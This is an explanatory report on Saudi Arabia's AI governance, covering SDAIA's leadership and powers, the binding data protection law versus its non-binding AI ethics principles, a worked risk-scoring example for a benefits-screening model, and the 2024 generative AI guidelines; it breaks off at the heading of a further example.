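# Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles, generative AI guidelines and the ICAIRE research center

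## Who leads Saudi AI policy and how they describe regulation and risk

Saudi Arabia has no law specific to artificial intelligence. The government steers the technology mainly through the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a body in Riyadh that drafts national AI policy and enforces the country's data protection law. In September 2023, SDAIA published its AI Ethics Principles, which set out seven principles and controls for applying them. In January 2024 it added two sets of Generative AI Guidelines, one for government and one for the public, on tools that produce text, images or other content. SDAIA also backs the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), an institute in Riyadh that works under the auspices of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

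In 2026 SDAIA issued a national framework for managing AI risks and released two draft policies for public comment. The draft on responsible AI would introduce binding duties, and the "AI First" draft would push public bodies to adopt AI.

### The authority and its leaders

King Salman created SDAIA by Royal Order A/471 on 30 August 2019. The order, which appears in English in Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019), ties the authority directly to the Prime Minister and gives it a board under the Deputy Prime Minister. SDAIA has three bodies under it: the existing National Information Center and the new National Center for Artificial Intelligence and National Data Management Office. A separate order of the same date named eight members to the first board. Four held security or intelligence posts: the interior minister, the national security adviser, and the heads of General Intelligence and State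 Security. The other four were the ministers of commerce, finance, communications and economy.

The mandate came about four months later, in Resolution 292 of the Council of Ministers, the Saudi cabinet. In an overview on JD Supra, the law firm White & Case says it requires SDAIA to develop policies, governance mechanisms, standards and controls for data and AI, and to monitor compliance once it has issued them. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* describes the resolution as making SDAIA the main authority for regulation, development, oversight and coordination.

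SDAIA describes its own role even more broadly. In its framework of occupational standards, *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*, it calls itself the national reference for regulating, developing and handling data and AI, and claims primary competence for operations, research and innovation in the sector. SDAIA also builds and runs services as well as writing rules. Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) lists cloud services and the safeguarding of national data among SDAIA's functions.

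Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs SDAIA's board. When SDAIA issued its first strategy, the *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), the King was still Prime Minister and the Crown Prince was his deputy. The Crown Prince has since become Prime Minister and kept the chair, so he now holds both offices that the 2019 order placed above SDAIA: Prime Minister, to whom it reports, and chairman of its board. The newspaper Okaz gave him both titles when it reported the Cabinet's decision to name 2026 the Year of AI. On 13 August 2026 the King reconstituted the Cabinet under him with its current members, according to The National's *Saudi King reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026).

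Abdullah Alghamdi is the authority's president and holds the rank of minister. He is a software engineer who earned his doctorate at the University of Sheffield in 1997. He became a professor at King Saud University in Riyadh, where he established the country's first software engineering department. In 2010 he founded a center for command and control systems that later became Thakaa, a center for AI and other emerging technologies.

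On the day the King created SDAIA, he appointed Abdullah al-Ghamdi director of the National Information Center, and later in 2019 he made him president of SDAIA. Saudipedia's *Abdullah Sharaf al-Ghamdi* (2025), which lists SDAIA as a source, credits him with leading the team that drafted the proposal for the authority. He was still president on 15 September 2026, when Hassan (2026) covered his appearance in Riyadh for Arab News in *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*.

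### What binds and what guides

SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles advise companies on fairness, transparency and human oversight, but nobody can fine a company merely for ignoring this advice. The Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) is a binding statute, and SDAIA's committees can penalise companies that break it. The PDPL would apply, for example, to a company that wants to train a chatbot on its customers' records.

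The law firm CMS reported in its 2026 *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* that the country had no AI-specific law and had announced no formal process to enact one. A draft from April 2025, known as the Global AI Hub Law, would let foreign entities host data in Saudi Arabia under their own legislation, an arrangement known as a "data embassy", but it doesn't address how AI systems should behave. CMS classes SDAIA's guidelines and frameworks as non-binding unless they connect to an enforceable law, such as the PDPL. White & Case reached the same view, though it also treated the AI Ethics Principles as a draft.

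The King issued the PDPL in September 2021 and amended it in March 2023, going by the decree numbers and Hijri dates in Riyadh Daily's *Specialized Committees Consider Personal Data Protection Law Violations in Saudi Arabia*. (CMS dates the decree to 2024, when full enforcement began.) The law took effect on 14 September 2023, and data controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, had one more year to comply. It covers the collection, processing and transfer abroad of personal data, and the rights of the people concerned. It can therefore apply to AI developers when they train a model, run it or sell it to others. Fines reach SAR 5 million, about $1.3 million, and can double for repeat violations, according to Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026).

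SDAIA uses these powers. In January 2026 the state news agency reported that SDAIA's committees had issued 48 decisions confirming violations during the previous year. Riyadh Daily's *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations* gives the same figure. The cases included unlawful collection and processing of personal data and disclosure without legal justification. Around the middle of 2026 Okaz reported further decisions, some of them for failure to appoint a data protection officer where the law requires one. The 48 decisions concern data controllers of every kind, so they show that the PDPL is enforced but do not measure enforcement against AI.

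Saleh, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that SDAIA was to supervise the PDPL for at least the first two years, after which the government would consider transferring that role. Those two years have passed, and Okaz still described SDAIA as the supervisor in mid-2026.

Other regulators have binding powers that affect AI indirectly. The central bank, the food and drug authority and the aviation authority regulate their own sectors, and the Communications, Space and Technology Commission regulates cloud computing and data centers. The National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) enforces security controls. In summer 2026 it consulted on AI cybersecurity guidelines that also cover agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own.

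| Instrument | Force | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| PDPL and its regulations | Binding law | SDAIA and its committees |
| Government data policies | Binding on public bodies | National Data Management Office |
| Cybersecurity controls | Binding on the entities they cover | NCA |
| AI Ethics Principles and Generative AI Guidelines | Guidance | Organisations and users themselves |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance | Organisations themselves |
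| Draft Responsible AI Policy (April 2026) | Proposal with mandatory duties | SDAIA, if adopted |
| Draft "AI First" policy (June 2026) | Proposal for public bodies | Public bodies, if adopted |

SDAIA's terms tend to blur the distinctions in the table's middle column. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Builds Regulatory Environment for Data, AI to Promote Responsible Use* lists both the PDPL and an index that scores how well government bodies manage data among the authority's "regulatory tools", and includes the ethics principles among 10 "regulatory documents". By September 2026 an SDAIA adviser was speaking of more than 12 tools. Most of them carry no penalty, so the count is very little help in judging how strictly Saudi Arabia regulates AI.

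### What officials said in September 2026

Riyadh hosted UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in mid-September 2026. At a press briefing on 14 September, SDAIA's Alghamdi warned that fast innovation could aggravate the risks of decisions made by AI systems unless it came with clear rules on governance and accountability. According to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تحذر من مخاطر تسارع الذكاء الاصطناعي دون حوكمة* (2026), he reasoned that AI systems can process huge volumes of information and make decisions at a speed people would struggle to match, and that the danger comes when somebody assigns consequential decisions to those systems without enough oversight. He added that the aim was not to slow innovation but to match it with governance that preserves the human role.

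This position is difficult to put into practice because organisations hand decisions to AI systems largely for their speed, and that speed makes the results hard for staff to check. A reviewer who has to approve a thousand decisions an hour isn't exercising much oversight. An organisation must either accept slower decisions in the cases that matter most or settle for checking a sample afterwards. In his reported remarks, Alghamdi does not say which he would choose or which decisions he counts as consequential. He did say that the ethics principles should apply from a system's design through to its use, which would at least put some of the checking before decisions are made.

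The next day, Abdulrahman Habib, SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, told the newspaper that "humans are more dangerous than AI" because people build the technology and decide how to use it. In Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), he also argued that people usually fear what they do not know, and that using AI gradually and learning about its risks eases the fear. He said governance lets a country get the most out of AI while limiting the harm.

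Habib's slogan describes fraud, surveillance and careless deployment reasonably well, but it fits less well when a system does something that neither its builder nor its user wanted. Habib seemed to allow for this in the same interview. He said AI differs from other information technology because it can reason, infer, see, hear and carry out tasks, and he concluded that such systems need clear limits on their permissions and clear operating boundaries. There would be little reason to restrict a machine's permissions if the danger lay only in human intentions. The slogan is probably best read as a claim that people remain responsible for the systems they build and deploy.

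SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Alshahrani, said that Saudi Arabia no longer concentrated only on adopting AI and had become a partner in developing the frameworks that govern it. He said work on the ethics principles began in 2021 and a first Saudi document followed in 2022, a year before the version now in use. The figures he gave in Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026) show government spending on AI rising by about 56% between 2023 and 2024, which suggests that adoption was still moving quickly. By saying "only", he described governance as an addition to the drive for adoption.

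(Some of the numbers from that week need care. Alghamdi said that more than 1.2 million people had joined the national programme to train a million Saudis in AI. A day later Alshahrani put the number of trainees at just over 120,000. They may have been counting different things, but Al-Eqtisadiah printed the second figure without reconciling it with the first.)

In Al-Eqtisadiah's reports, none of the three men addressed loss of human control over advanced AI systems, regulation of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time) or a pause in AI development. These are only three newspaper articles, so Saudi officials may have discussed these subjects elsewhere. Alghamdi came closest to discussing a pause when he ruled out slowing innovation as a goal. SDAIA's risk framework comes closest to addressing control. Gowling WLG lists "loss of human control" among the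 framework's risks, but in the same category as over-reliance and excessive trust, which suggests more concern about people who stop paying attention than about systems that resist correction.

### The "AI First" draft

Less than three months before the forum, SDAIA invited comments on its draft "AI First" policy. Sada's *“سدايا” تدعو العموم والجهات إلى إبداء مرئياتهم حيال سياسة الذكاء الاصطناعي أولًا* (2026) summarised the draft on 29 June. The policy would apply to public bodies, and SDAIA recommends that private firms, and companies in which the state holds shares, draw on it for their own policies. Public bodies would have to consider AI's potential when planning their work, organising their workforce, designing services, developing processes and preparing purchases and contracts.

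The draft reaches into nearly everything a ministry does, but its conditions would allow an official to reject a proposed AI system. Government bodies should use AI where they have shown that it is suitable and feasible, and the principles include "value before technology", gradual adoption, responsible use, human empowerment and sovereignty over data. SDAIA also wants agencies to measure the effect on performance and users' experience, and it presents the policy as a way to move beyond experimental or cosmetic uses of AI.

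It is less certain that officials would feel free to decide against using AI. Requiring an agency to consider AI in every plan makes it the default, and people who depart from a default usually have to explain themselves. Under "AI First", a manager may have to justify not automating a benefits decision, whereas automating it would follow national policy. Alghamdi's warning about consequential decisions matters most here, because public bodies decide on benefits, permits and medical care. The two positions are compatible on paper, but they remain so in practice only if agencies properly assess whether AI is suitable and someone reviews how they did it.

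### One authority for promotion and oversight

SDAIA would often have that role, and it also wrote the adoption policy. The authority has treated this combination as a strength from the beginning. In the 2020 strategy, it said its purpose was to set the national agenda, coordinate its implementation across government and oversee its execution by the three bodies beneath it. It listed its direct link to the top of the state among the country's competitive advantages, adding that "very few entities around the world have been given such an empowerment."

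The strategy does not directly answer the charge of a conflict of interest, but one can build a defense from it. Saudi Arabia wanted to move quickly and combine data scattered across government, which calls for a body that other ministries cannot ignore. It also wanted investment, and SDAIA argued that a stable framework with privacy and ethics standards benefits both investors and the public. On this view, regulation helps make the country attractive to investors, so the authority that promotes AI has its own reasons to regulate it well. One could also argue, though SDAIA did not, that staff who build and run AI systems know better than outsiders where those systems fail.

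The case is strongest where good rules also help growth, as they often do in data security. It is weaker where a safeguard would cost money, delay a launch or stop a project. The strategy's aims favor growth. SDAIA promised "the most welcoming legislation" for data and AI businesses, and its targets for 2030 include about 300 startups, SAR 75 billion in investment (some $20 billion) and basic AI training for 40% of the workforce. One target covers the maturity of legislation, but none covers harm avoided, complaints resolved or unsafe systems withdrawn. SDAIA can still enforce the rules strictly, but doing so would contribute little to meeting these targets.

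A second problem is that SDAIA supervises its own AI work. It includes the National Information Center, which hosts government data and uses AI to advise decision-makers, and the National Center for AI, which develops AI systems. If one of their systems mishandled personal data, the complaint would ordinarily go to SDAIA committees that follow rules of procedure SDAIA wrote. The separate regulators for cybersecurity, telecoms, finance and health provide some outside scrutiny, each within its own field. There is less scrutiny from above, because SDAIA reports to the Prime Minister, who is also its chairman.

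None of this proves that SDAIA has been lenient with anyone, and the 48 decisions of 2025 suggest that it does not avoid enforcement altogether. A better test would be how many of those decisions concerned government bodies, and whether any concerned SDAIA's own services. For now the conflict matters mostly in data protection, because SDAIA's AI documents impose no penalties. The draft Responsible AI Policy would change that. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026) describes a version in which SDAIA would accredit the safety tests of high-risk systems before their release and could order the suspension of such systems, presumably including ones that public bodies had adopted at SDAIA's urging.

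## How to apply the AI Ethics Principles to an AI system

### The draft and the final text

In 2021, SDAIA began work that led to a draft of the AI Ethics Principles, which it released for public consultation during a summit in Riyadh in September 2022, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022). A year later, SDAIA announced on social media that it had approved the final version. Lexis Middle East's *Saudi Arabia* (2023) compared this version with the draft.

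The 2023 AI Ethics Principles are final, although sources label the document differently. The lawyer Nick O'Connell calls it version 2.0 in GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*, because he counts the 2022 draft as 1.0. SDAIA labels it the "first edition" on the cover of its Arabic text. White & Case calls it a "draft" in JD Supra's *AI Watch*, which is hard to reconcile with the approval SDAIA announced.

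The 2022 draft let developers build a non-compliant system if they showed good cause, such as public health, saving lives or the vital interests of the Kingdom. SDAIA later removed this waiver, which O'Connell takes as a sign that it wants ethics to underpin every AI project. SDAIA also added the risk categories, the optional registration and the badges, so most of the procedure below dates from 2023.

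### What the seven principles ask of a developer

SDAIA divides the life of an AI system into four stages: planning and design, data preparation, building and measuring performance, and deployment and monitoring. It sets controls for each principle at these stages. The table lists the main requirements from the Arabic text.

| Principle | What a developer should do |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Look for bias in the data and the algorithm, choose a measure of fairness, and set the limit beyond which a result counts as unfair |
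| Privacy and security | Use only the personal data the system needs, mask identities where possible, and protect the data and the model from attack |
| Humanity | Design around human rights and Saudi cultural values, and avoid deceiving or manipulating people |
| Social and environmental benefits | Consider harm to society and the environment from the start, and show what benefit the system should bring |
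| Reliability and safety | Test the system under unexpected conditions, and have people oversee irreversible or life-and-death decisions |
| Transparency and explainability | Make automated decisions traceable, explain them to the people they affect, and provide a way to complain |
| Accountability and responsibility | Name the people who answer for each decision, and let authorised staff intervene |

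These demands can conflict. SDAIA acknowledges that making a model easier to explain may reduce its performance somewhat, and it recommends weighing the drawbacks against the benefits. It gives no similar advice for the humanity principle, which includes both human rights and the Kingdom's cultural values, so a developer who thinks the two diverge in a particular case has to decide how to resolve the conflict without guidance.

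### Checking scope and choosing a risk category

To illustrate the steps, suppose a ministry builds a model to screen benefit applications. It tests the model on 1,000 applicants whom caseworkers have already found eligible, 500 from each of two regions. The model wrongly rejects 20 people (4%) in region A and 60 people (12%) in region B.

The ministry first checks whether the principles apply to it. They do, because they cover any individual or public, private or non-profit body that develops or adopts AI systems. They would also apply if the ministry bought the model from a contractor. In that case, SDAIA expects the ministry to check before the purchase that the contractor has paid attention to AI ethics and that all the documentation is accessible.

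It is less clear how far the ministry has to comply. O'Connell noticed that the scope sounds obligatory in some places and optional in others. In its Arabic definitions, SDAIA says that an adopting entity (an organisation that applies the principles to its own systems) must comply with them. Yet it measures compliance only among entities that choose to register. Since the principles are guidance, "must" is best read as describing what proper adoption involves.

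Next the ministry places its model in one of four risk categories:

- Little or no risk: SDAIA places no restrictions on systems such as spam filters, though it recommends that they follow the principles.
- Limited risk: the principles apply.
- High risk to fundamental human rights: the system must also undergo assessments before and after a conformity check, and the organisation must consider any relevant laws.
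- Unacceptable risk: SDAIA does not allow the system. Its examples are social classification, the exploitation of children, and distorting people's behavior in ways likely to harm them physically or psychologically.

SDAIA doesn't mention benefits in any risk category. The ministry should probably choose high risk, because a wrongful rejection can deprive a family of income it is entitled to. If the model also rated applicants on their opinions or the people they associate with, it would come close to the social classification that SDAIA rules out.

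The ministry chooses the system's risk category itself, and a lower category means less work. SDAIA's only example of limited risk is technical programs related to function, development and performance, which is vague enough that an official could apply it to many systems. SDAIA also doesn't specify who should carry out the assessments of high-risk systems.

### Scoring the risk with the 2026 framework

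The 2023 text includes instructions for organisations to assess and manage risks, but no scale for measuring them. SDAIA supplied one in its National AI Risk Management Framework, which it adopted on 14 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Gowling WLG dates the publication to April 2026, but may be referring to an earlier version, since the US International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT* reports on a draft.

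SDAIA wrote the framework for three groups. Developers should build risk management into the design, training and testing of a model. Operators need clear rules for running and supervising the model every day. Policymakers should check whether existing regulations are adequate and write policies that are proportionate to the risk.

Gowling WLG describes a five-phase cycle: defining the context and scope, identifying risks, assessing them, treating them, and monitoring the results. SDAIA's announcement (*SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*, Al Riyadh Daily) has four phases because it combines identification and assessment. In the assessment phase, an organisation gives each risk two scores, each from 1 to 4.

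| Score | Likelihood per year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: less than 1% | Low |
| 2 | Unlikely: 1–10% | Medium |
| 3 | Likely: 10–50% | High |
| 4 | Near-certain: 50% or more | Catastrophic |

It then multiplies the scores. A result of 1 or 2 is low, 3 to 6 is medium, 8 to 12 is high, and 16 is catastrophic. The impact score depends on how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how sensitive the data or decisions are, and how quickly someone can remedy the harm.

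The ministry first has to define exactly which event it is scoring. If the event is that the model wrongly rejects at least some eligible people in region B this year, the likelihood is near-certain (4). If caseworkers usually correct mistakes within days, the ministry might rate the impact as medium (2), for a score of 8. If families go without money for months, the impact is high (3) and the score is 12. Both scores fall in the high band.

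The same test could produce a lower risk score if the ministry scored the chance that the model rejects a given eligible applicant. Over both regions that chance is 8%, which is "unlikely" (2), and with a high impact (3) the score is 6, or medium. For region B alone the chance is 12%, which is "likely" (3), and the score rises to 9, or high. The scale refers to likelihood per year, which favors scoring the event for the whole system. Still, a reviewer should ask how the ministry defined the event before relying on the rating.

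Multiplication also gives rare disasters low scores. A catastrophic event with less than a 1% chance per year scores 4, the same as a near-certain nuisance. Only a near-certain catastrophe reaches the top band. SDAIA reserves "catastrophic" for threats to public safety, the loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive data, so managers would be wise to examine those risks whatever their score. SDAIA also counts uncertainty about a model's behavior as part of risk, but the formula has no separate term for it.

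After scoring the risk, the ministry can avoid it by changing or stopping the system, reduce it with safeguards, transfer part of it by contract or insurance, or accept what remains. As a safeguard, it might send every rejection to a caseworker before telling the applicant. It would then give that safeguard an owner, a timeline and a measure of success, and score the risk again. Finally, it would decide whether to approve the system, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it.

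SDAIA's worked example involves a much safer system: a language model that helps government staff draft internal reports, with no sensitive data and a person checking all outputs. Gowling WLG notes that the example covers eight risks, all rated medium. This shows that even a simple tool should have some documentation, but it also suggests that a "medium" rating won't help managers much in deciding what to fix first.

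The ministry needs both a risk category and risk scores, because the 2023 categories apply to whole systems and the 2026 scores apply to individual risks. Gowling WLG describes no rule for converting one into the other.

### Applying controls from design to monitoring

SDAIA wants developers to use the planning stage to identify the groups a system could harm, choose a measure of fairness and set the limit between fair and unfair. The model approves 96% of eligible applicants in region A and 88% in region B. Eligible applicants in region B are therefore approved about 92% as often, which sounds tolerable, but they are wrongly rejected three times as often. If the ministry sets the measure and the limit before the test, it can't pick whichever comparison looks better.

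Suppose the ministry had allowed a gap of up to 2 percentage points in wrongful rejections. The actual gap is 8 points, so the model fails. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 500 people in each region the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 11 points.

In the data stage, the ministry would look for a cause. Perhaps region B had too few cases in the training data, or its income records were out of date. SDAIA tells developers to keep sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, out of the model's inputs unless they can justify including it. Region is not on SDAIA's list, but it can be a proxy for something that is. Deleting the region field might not help, since other fields may carry the same information. Either way, the ministry should keep a record of region for testing, or it could no longer see the gap.

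At the building stage, the fairness controls require the ministry to give the reasons when a model fails its evaluation, but they don't expressly forbid launching it. Under the accountability principle, the responsible staff should approve a model only after successful tests. Together, the two controls mean that the ministry should fix the model and test it again, but an official who wants to launch quickly could cite the fairness control alone to justify a launch.

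Once the model is in use, the ministry has to keep measuring the gap and investigate if it exceeds the limit. It should tell applicants that an AI system processed their case, explain the result and handle complaints. The principles may not require a caseworker to review every rejection. SDAIA specifically requires human oversight where decisions are irreversible or a matter of life and death, and officials can usually reverse a benefits decision. The accountability principle calls for human oversight in general but leaves its extent to the organisation.

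### Appointing the people responsible

O'Connell highlights the Responsible AI Officer and the AI System Assessor, two posts that adopting entities must fill. The Arabic text lists four roles. The head of the organisation or its chief data officer approves the ethics plan and the annual report, and deals with SDAIA. A compliance officer develops the strategy and makes sure staff and outside parties follow the rules. The Responsible AI Officer runs the daily work, and the AI System Assessor audits the systems.

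In the example, the Responsible AI Officer would put the 2-point limit in the ethics plan and track the gap. The assessor would check the test, report the failure and review any AI products the ministry buys. The compliance officer would take the problem to the chief data officer, who could resolve it, delegate it or escalate it to SDAIA.

The assessor can be a person or a company, so the ministry could hire an outside auditor. This would be wise because SDAIA does not require the assessor to be independent of the team that built the model, and an employee may be lenient when assessing a project the minister favors.

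### Self-assessment, registration and badges

SDAIA's principles come with a checklist of 75 yes-or-no questions: 28 on planning, 14 on data, 13 on building and 20 on deployment. The questions include whether the organisation can shut the system down, whether users know they are talking to a machine, and whether people can get compensation for harm. In December 2024 SDAIA also launched an online self-assessment tool for government agencies, companies and independent developers. El Independiente's *Saudi Arabia shows leadership in AI ethics with online self-assessment tool* (2024) covered the launch in promotional terms.

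Most of the checklist's questions are about whether a procedure exists. The ministry could truthfully answer yes to the question about having a process and quantitative analysis for detecting bias, because its analysis revealed the 12%. An organisation can therefore do well on the checklist even if its model treats people badly, so the ministry should attach its actual error rates to its answers.

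Registration with SDAIA is optional. SDAIA can review registered organisations' checklist progress, internal or external assessment results, performance targets and any badges. It awards badges at five levels (Aware, Adopting, Compliant, Assured and Pioneer), each valid for one year, according to Zawya's *SDAIA explores AI regulation and governance in the Kingdom*. Organisations with the best results can also receive an accreditation certificate, as SDAIA announced in Zawya's *SDAIA grants accreditation certificate to AI service providers in Saudi Arabia*.

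Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA's National Data Management Office Director Awards AI Service Provider Accreditation Certificates* reports that 40 entities received certificates from SDAIA at one event. Middle East AI News' *SDAIA certifies 40 AI Service Providers in Saudi Arabia* lists the technology firms Elm, Lucidya, Mozn, Quant and SCAI among them. In August 2026 the Ministry of Hajj and Umrah (2026) announced that it had won SDAIA's AI ethics seal for Nusuk AI, an assistant that answers pilgrims' questions, including some about religious rulings.

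None of these announcements includes an assessment, an error rate or the number of applicants SDAIA turned down. The Hajj ministry does not give its level, so a pilgrim can't tell whether Nusuk AI ranks as "Aware" or "Pioneer". *GAIN Summit Honours Culture Ministry with AI Ethics Medal* (Ajel News, 2024) reports that the Ministry of Culture won an earlier medal for being among the first to embrace the ethics project, in September 2022. SDAIA had only just published the draft then, so the medal seems to have rewarded enthusiasm more than results.

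### Whether a voluntary scheme is enough

Organisations with bad systems may simply not register. In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) studied the AI strategies of the six Gulf monarchies and described their approach as "soft regulation", which relies on strategies and ethical principles more than binding rules. They accept that this helps innovation move quickly, but warn that ethical standards may be hard to enforce and that governments may engage in "ethics-washing", professing ethics without acting on them. In *Digital Rights, AI, and the Law*, Khammassi and AlShanqityi (2025) found too little provision for algorithmic transparency in Saudi Arabia and recommended specialised oversight bodies.

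Lawyers disagree about how much power SDAIA has under the principles. The Arabic text makes SDAIA responsible for monitoring compliance but sets no penalties, so "enforcement authority", the description in Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia*, is too strong.

The best defense of the scheme is O'Connell's argument that principles, unlike a fixed checklist, can evolve. SDAIA's record partly supports this. In about four years it added risk categories, badges, an online tool and a scoring method, probably faster than it could have amended a statute. A principle such as fairness also covers systems that nobody had thought of in 2023. But SDAIA measures compliance partly with a checklist, and none of its additions so far has consequences for an organisation that ignores them. Its draft Responsible AI Policy would change that through mandatory registration and audits.

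Badges probably work best for companies that sell AI, because buyers can prefer a supplier with a current badge. A badge expires after a year, so the supplier has to keep up its efforts. Badges put far less pressure on the ministry in the example, because an applicant in region B cannot take her claim to another ministry.

### The state's own use of AI

The harshest criticism of the principles concerns surveillance. *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf*, published by the research center Arab Center Washington DC, argues that Gulf governments use ethics frameworks to project accountability while they expand monitoring. Its main Saudi example is a network of more than 1,600 AI cameras that the Riyadh municipality has installed in parks and squares to detect "unsafe or irregular behavior", with the state alone deciding what counts as irregular.

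SDAIA's Arabic text does not exempt security applications, although the center also claims that Gulf frameworks do. The text states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or large-scale surveillance, and SDAIA dropped the 2022 waiver for the Kingdom's vital interests. As written, the principles are stricter than the center suggests.

SDAIA doesn't define large-scale surveillance, and an agency judges its own systems. The rule on profiling has the same weakness. SDAIA permits systems that profile individuals or groups if the chief data officer approves them or if they follow a code of conduct from the sector's regulator. In a government body, the chief data officer heads that body's own data office, so a security agency could authorise its own profiling system and still comply with the rule.

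Human rights groups have said much more about Saudi surveillance in general than about the AI Ethics Principles, and their direct criticism of the principles is hard to find. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia calls for humanitarian AI after tightening screws on rights protesters* quotes Duaa Dhainy of the European Saudi Organization for Human Rights as saying "We fear [KSA] will use AI to pursue human rights defenders", but she was responding to the Riyadh AI Declaration of December 2024, not to the principles.

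The Arab Center thinks activists can still use the principles to hold governments to their own published standards. That is reasonable where people can safely ask a ministry for its error rates, but Dhainy told Computer Weekly that people in Saudi Arabia can face punishment just for asking the authorities to publish information. Most of the pressure would therefore have to come from abroad.

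## How to use generative AI under the 2024 guidelines and the draft Responsible AI Policy

Generative AI creates new text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a user's instructions, known as a prompt. SDAIA defines it as a machine learning model that can produce new examples similar to the data it learned from. Such a model can easily write convincing falsehoods, and much of SDAIA's advice deals with that problem.

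SDAIA published its guidelines for government on 10 January 2024 and its guidelines for the public a day later, according to DataGuidance's *SDAIA publishes guidelines on generative AI for Government and general public*. The first document is for government employees who use AI tools with government data. The second is also for companies and developers, which SDAIA counts as part of the public, so a private bank would use this version. SDAIA reissued the public version in Arabic as *Generative AI Principles for the Public* (2025), which covers the same seven risks that White & Case, writing on JD Supra, listed from the 2024 text.

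Both documents are only guidance. However, DataGuidance describes the government guidelines as largely a breakdown of mandatory rules on government data, so an official who ignores them may well break one of those rules.

### What government staff may do

Arab News' *Saudi data chiefs issue new guidelines on safe use of generative AI* (2024) lists some everyday uses, such as summarising and simplifying long texts and drafting memos, letters and job descriptions. Whether officials may use AI for these tasks depends on the data involved. SDAIA's *Data Classification Regulations* (2025) set the framework for classifying all data that public entities receive, produce or handle, whatever its form. CMS reports that the government guidelines prohibit the use of restricted data and require privacy and security controls. CMS does not specify which classification levels count as restricted, so staff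 should check a file's classification and ask if they are unsure.

Lawyers and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI policies, disagree on whether these data rules are binding. Walker, in *Guide to generative AI*, calls the government's data policies non-binding, while the OECD lists the classification rules as a regulation. Officials would be wise to treat the rules as binding.

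The guidelines also cover AI in critical decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published SDAIA Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidelines for Optimal Adoption in Government Entities*. CMS says a person must review every output, whether or not a decision depends on it. An AI tool may therefore inform a decision but should not make one unchecked.

Reading a two-line email is enough to review it properly. But if a tool drafts a memo recommending that a ministry revoke a clinic's licence, the reviewer needs to go back to the evidence, because a fluent summary can leave out an inspection that would have changed the decision.

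Each entity's data office oversees the ethical and legal side of using AI tools, so an official who is unsure whether a use is acceptable can ask the office. But the office can't oversee uses it doesn't know about, such as an official pasting a document into a chatbot on a personal phone.

### Advice for companies and the public

In its text for the public, SDAIA divides responsibility for false output between providers and users. Providers should estimate an answer's accuracy before displaying it, cite sources, and show a warning if the model can't produce an accurate, sourced answer. Users should check the content against trustworthy sources. The provider's estimate is the weak point, so users have to do most of the checking. SDAIA acknowledges that models sometimes invent "facts" with too much confidence, and a provider that relied on the model's own confidence would leave out the warning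 where users most need it.

SDAIA warns that services train their models on users' prompts and that other people may later see personal data entered in them. This isn't true of every service, but it is a sensible assumption for anyone who hasn't read the terms. SDAIA wants providers to let users refuse such training and delete their whole prompt history. Deleting the history doesn't undo training that has already happened, and SDAIA concedes that it is hard to make a model "forget". SDAIA also wants organisations to stop staff from entering classified information into outside tools, and to monitor compliance.

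The copyright advice is more demanding. Developers should license any protected work in their training data, and before using a model, customers should find out whether its developer used protected content. A small company has little chance of finding out, since developers rarely publish a full list of their training data, but it could ask the supplier for a contractual promise instead.

SDAIA also wants AI services to get creators' permission before generating content based on their work, and to pay creators whose work they train on. Its example is the image library Shutterstock, which lets contributors opt out of training and pays them from a fund when it uses their work. An opt-out is weaker than permission in advance, so the example only partly meets SDAIA's standard.

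The Saudi Authority for Intellectual Property has since issued separate guidelines on whether a company can own what an AI tool produces. Kammaz (2025), in *Guidelines on Copyright Principles for AI-Related Works*, explains that copyright does not protect output created without human intervention. It may protect work if a person has contributed enough to it, for example through detailed prompting or editing.

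Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, often of real people. SDAIA recommends watermarks that identify content as AI-generated, and wants providers to screen output for requests to transfer money and for the faces and voices of public figures. It also wants companies that rent out computing power to check customers' identity documents, as banks do. These checks could deter a fraudster who needs to rent a large system, but not one who runs a small model at home.

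SDAIA has separate Deepfakes Guidelines for developers, content creators, consumers and regulators. CMS says they cover consent, watermarking, security and detection, and list what to do and avoid in particular sectors. They are also non-binding.

The disclosure advice is easier to follow. A company should tell people when they are dealing with generative AI or reading something it wrote, and offer another channel to anyone who would rather deal with a person. Programmers should add a note to code generated with tools such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot.

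The two sets of guidelines differ mainly in their assumptions about the reader. Government staff have a data office, a classification system and a rule that a person reviews everything. SDAIA also gives them example scenarios and a checklist. A private user has to verify output alone, and a company has to write its own policy. The public version, however, contains far more advice for people who build AI systems, such as filtering dangerous information out of training data and checking who wants to use scientific models that could threaten safety.

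### An example: a file of citizens' complaints

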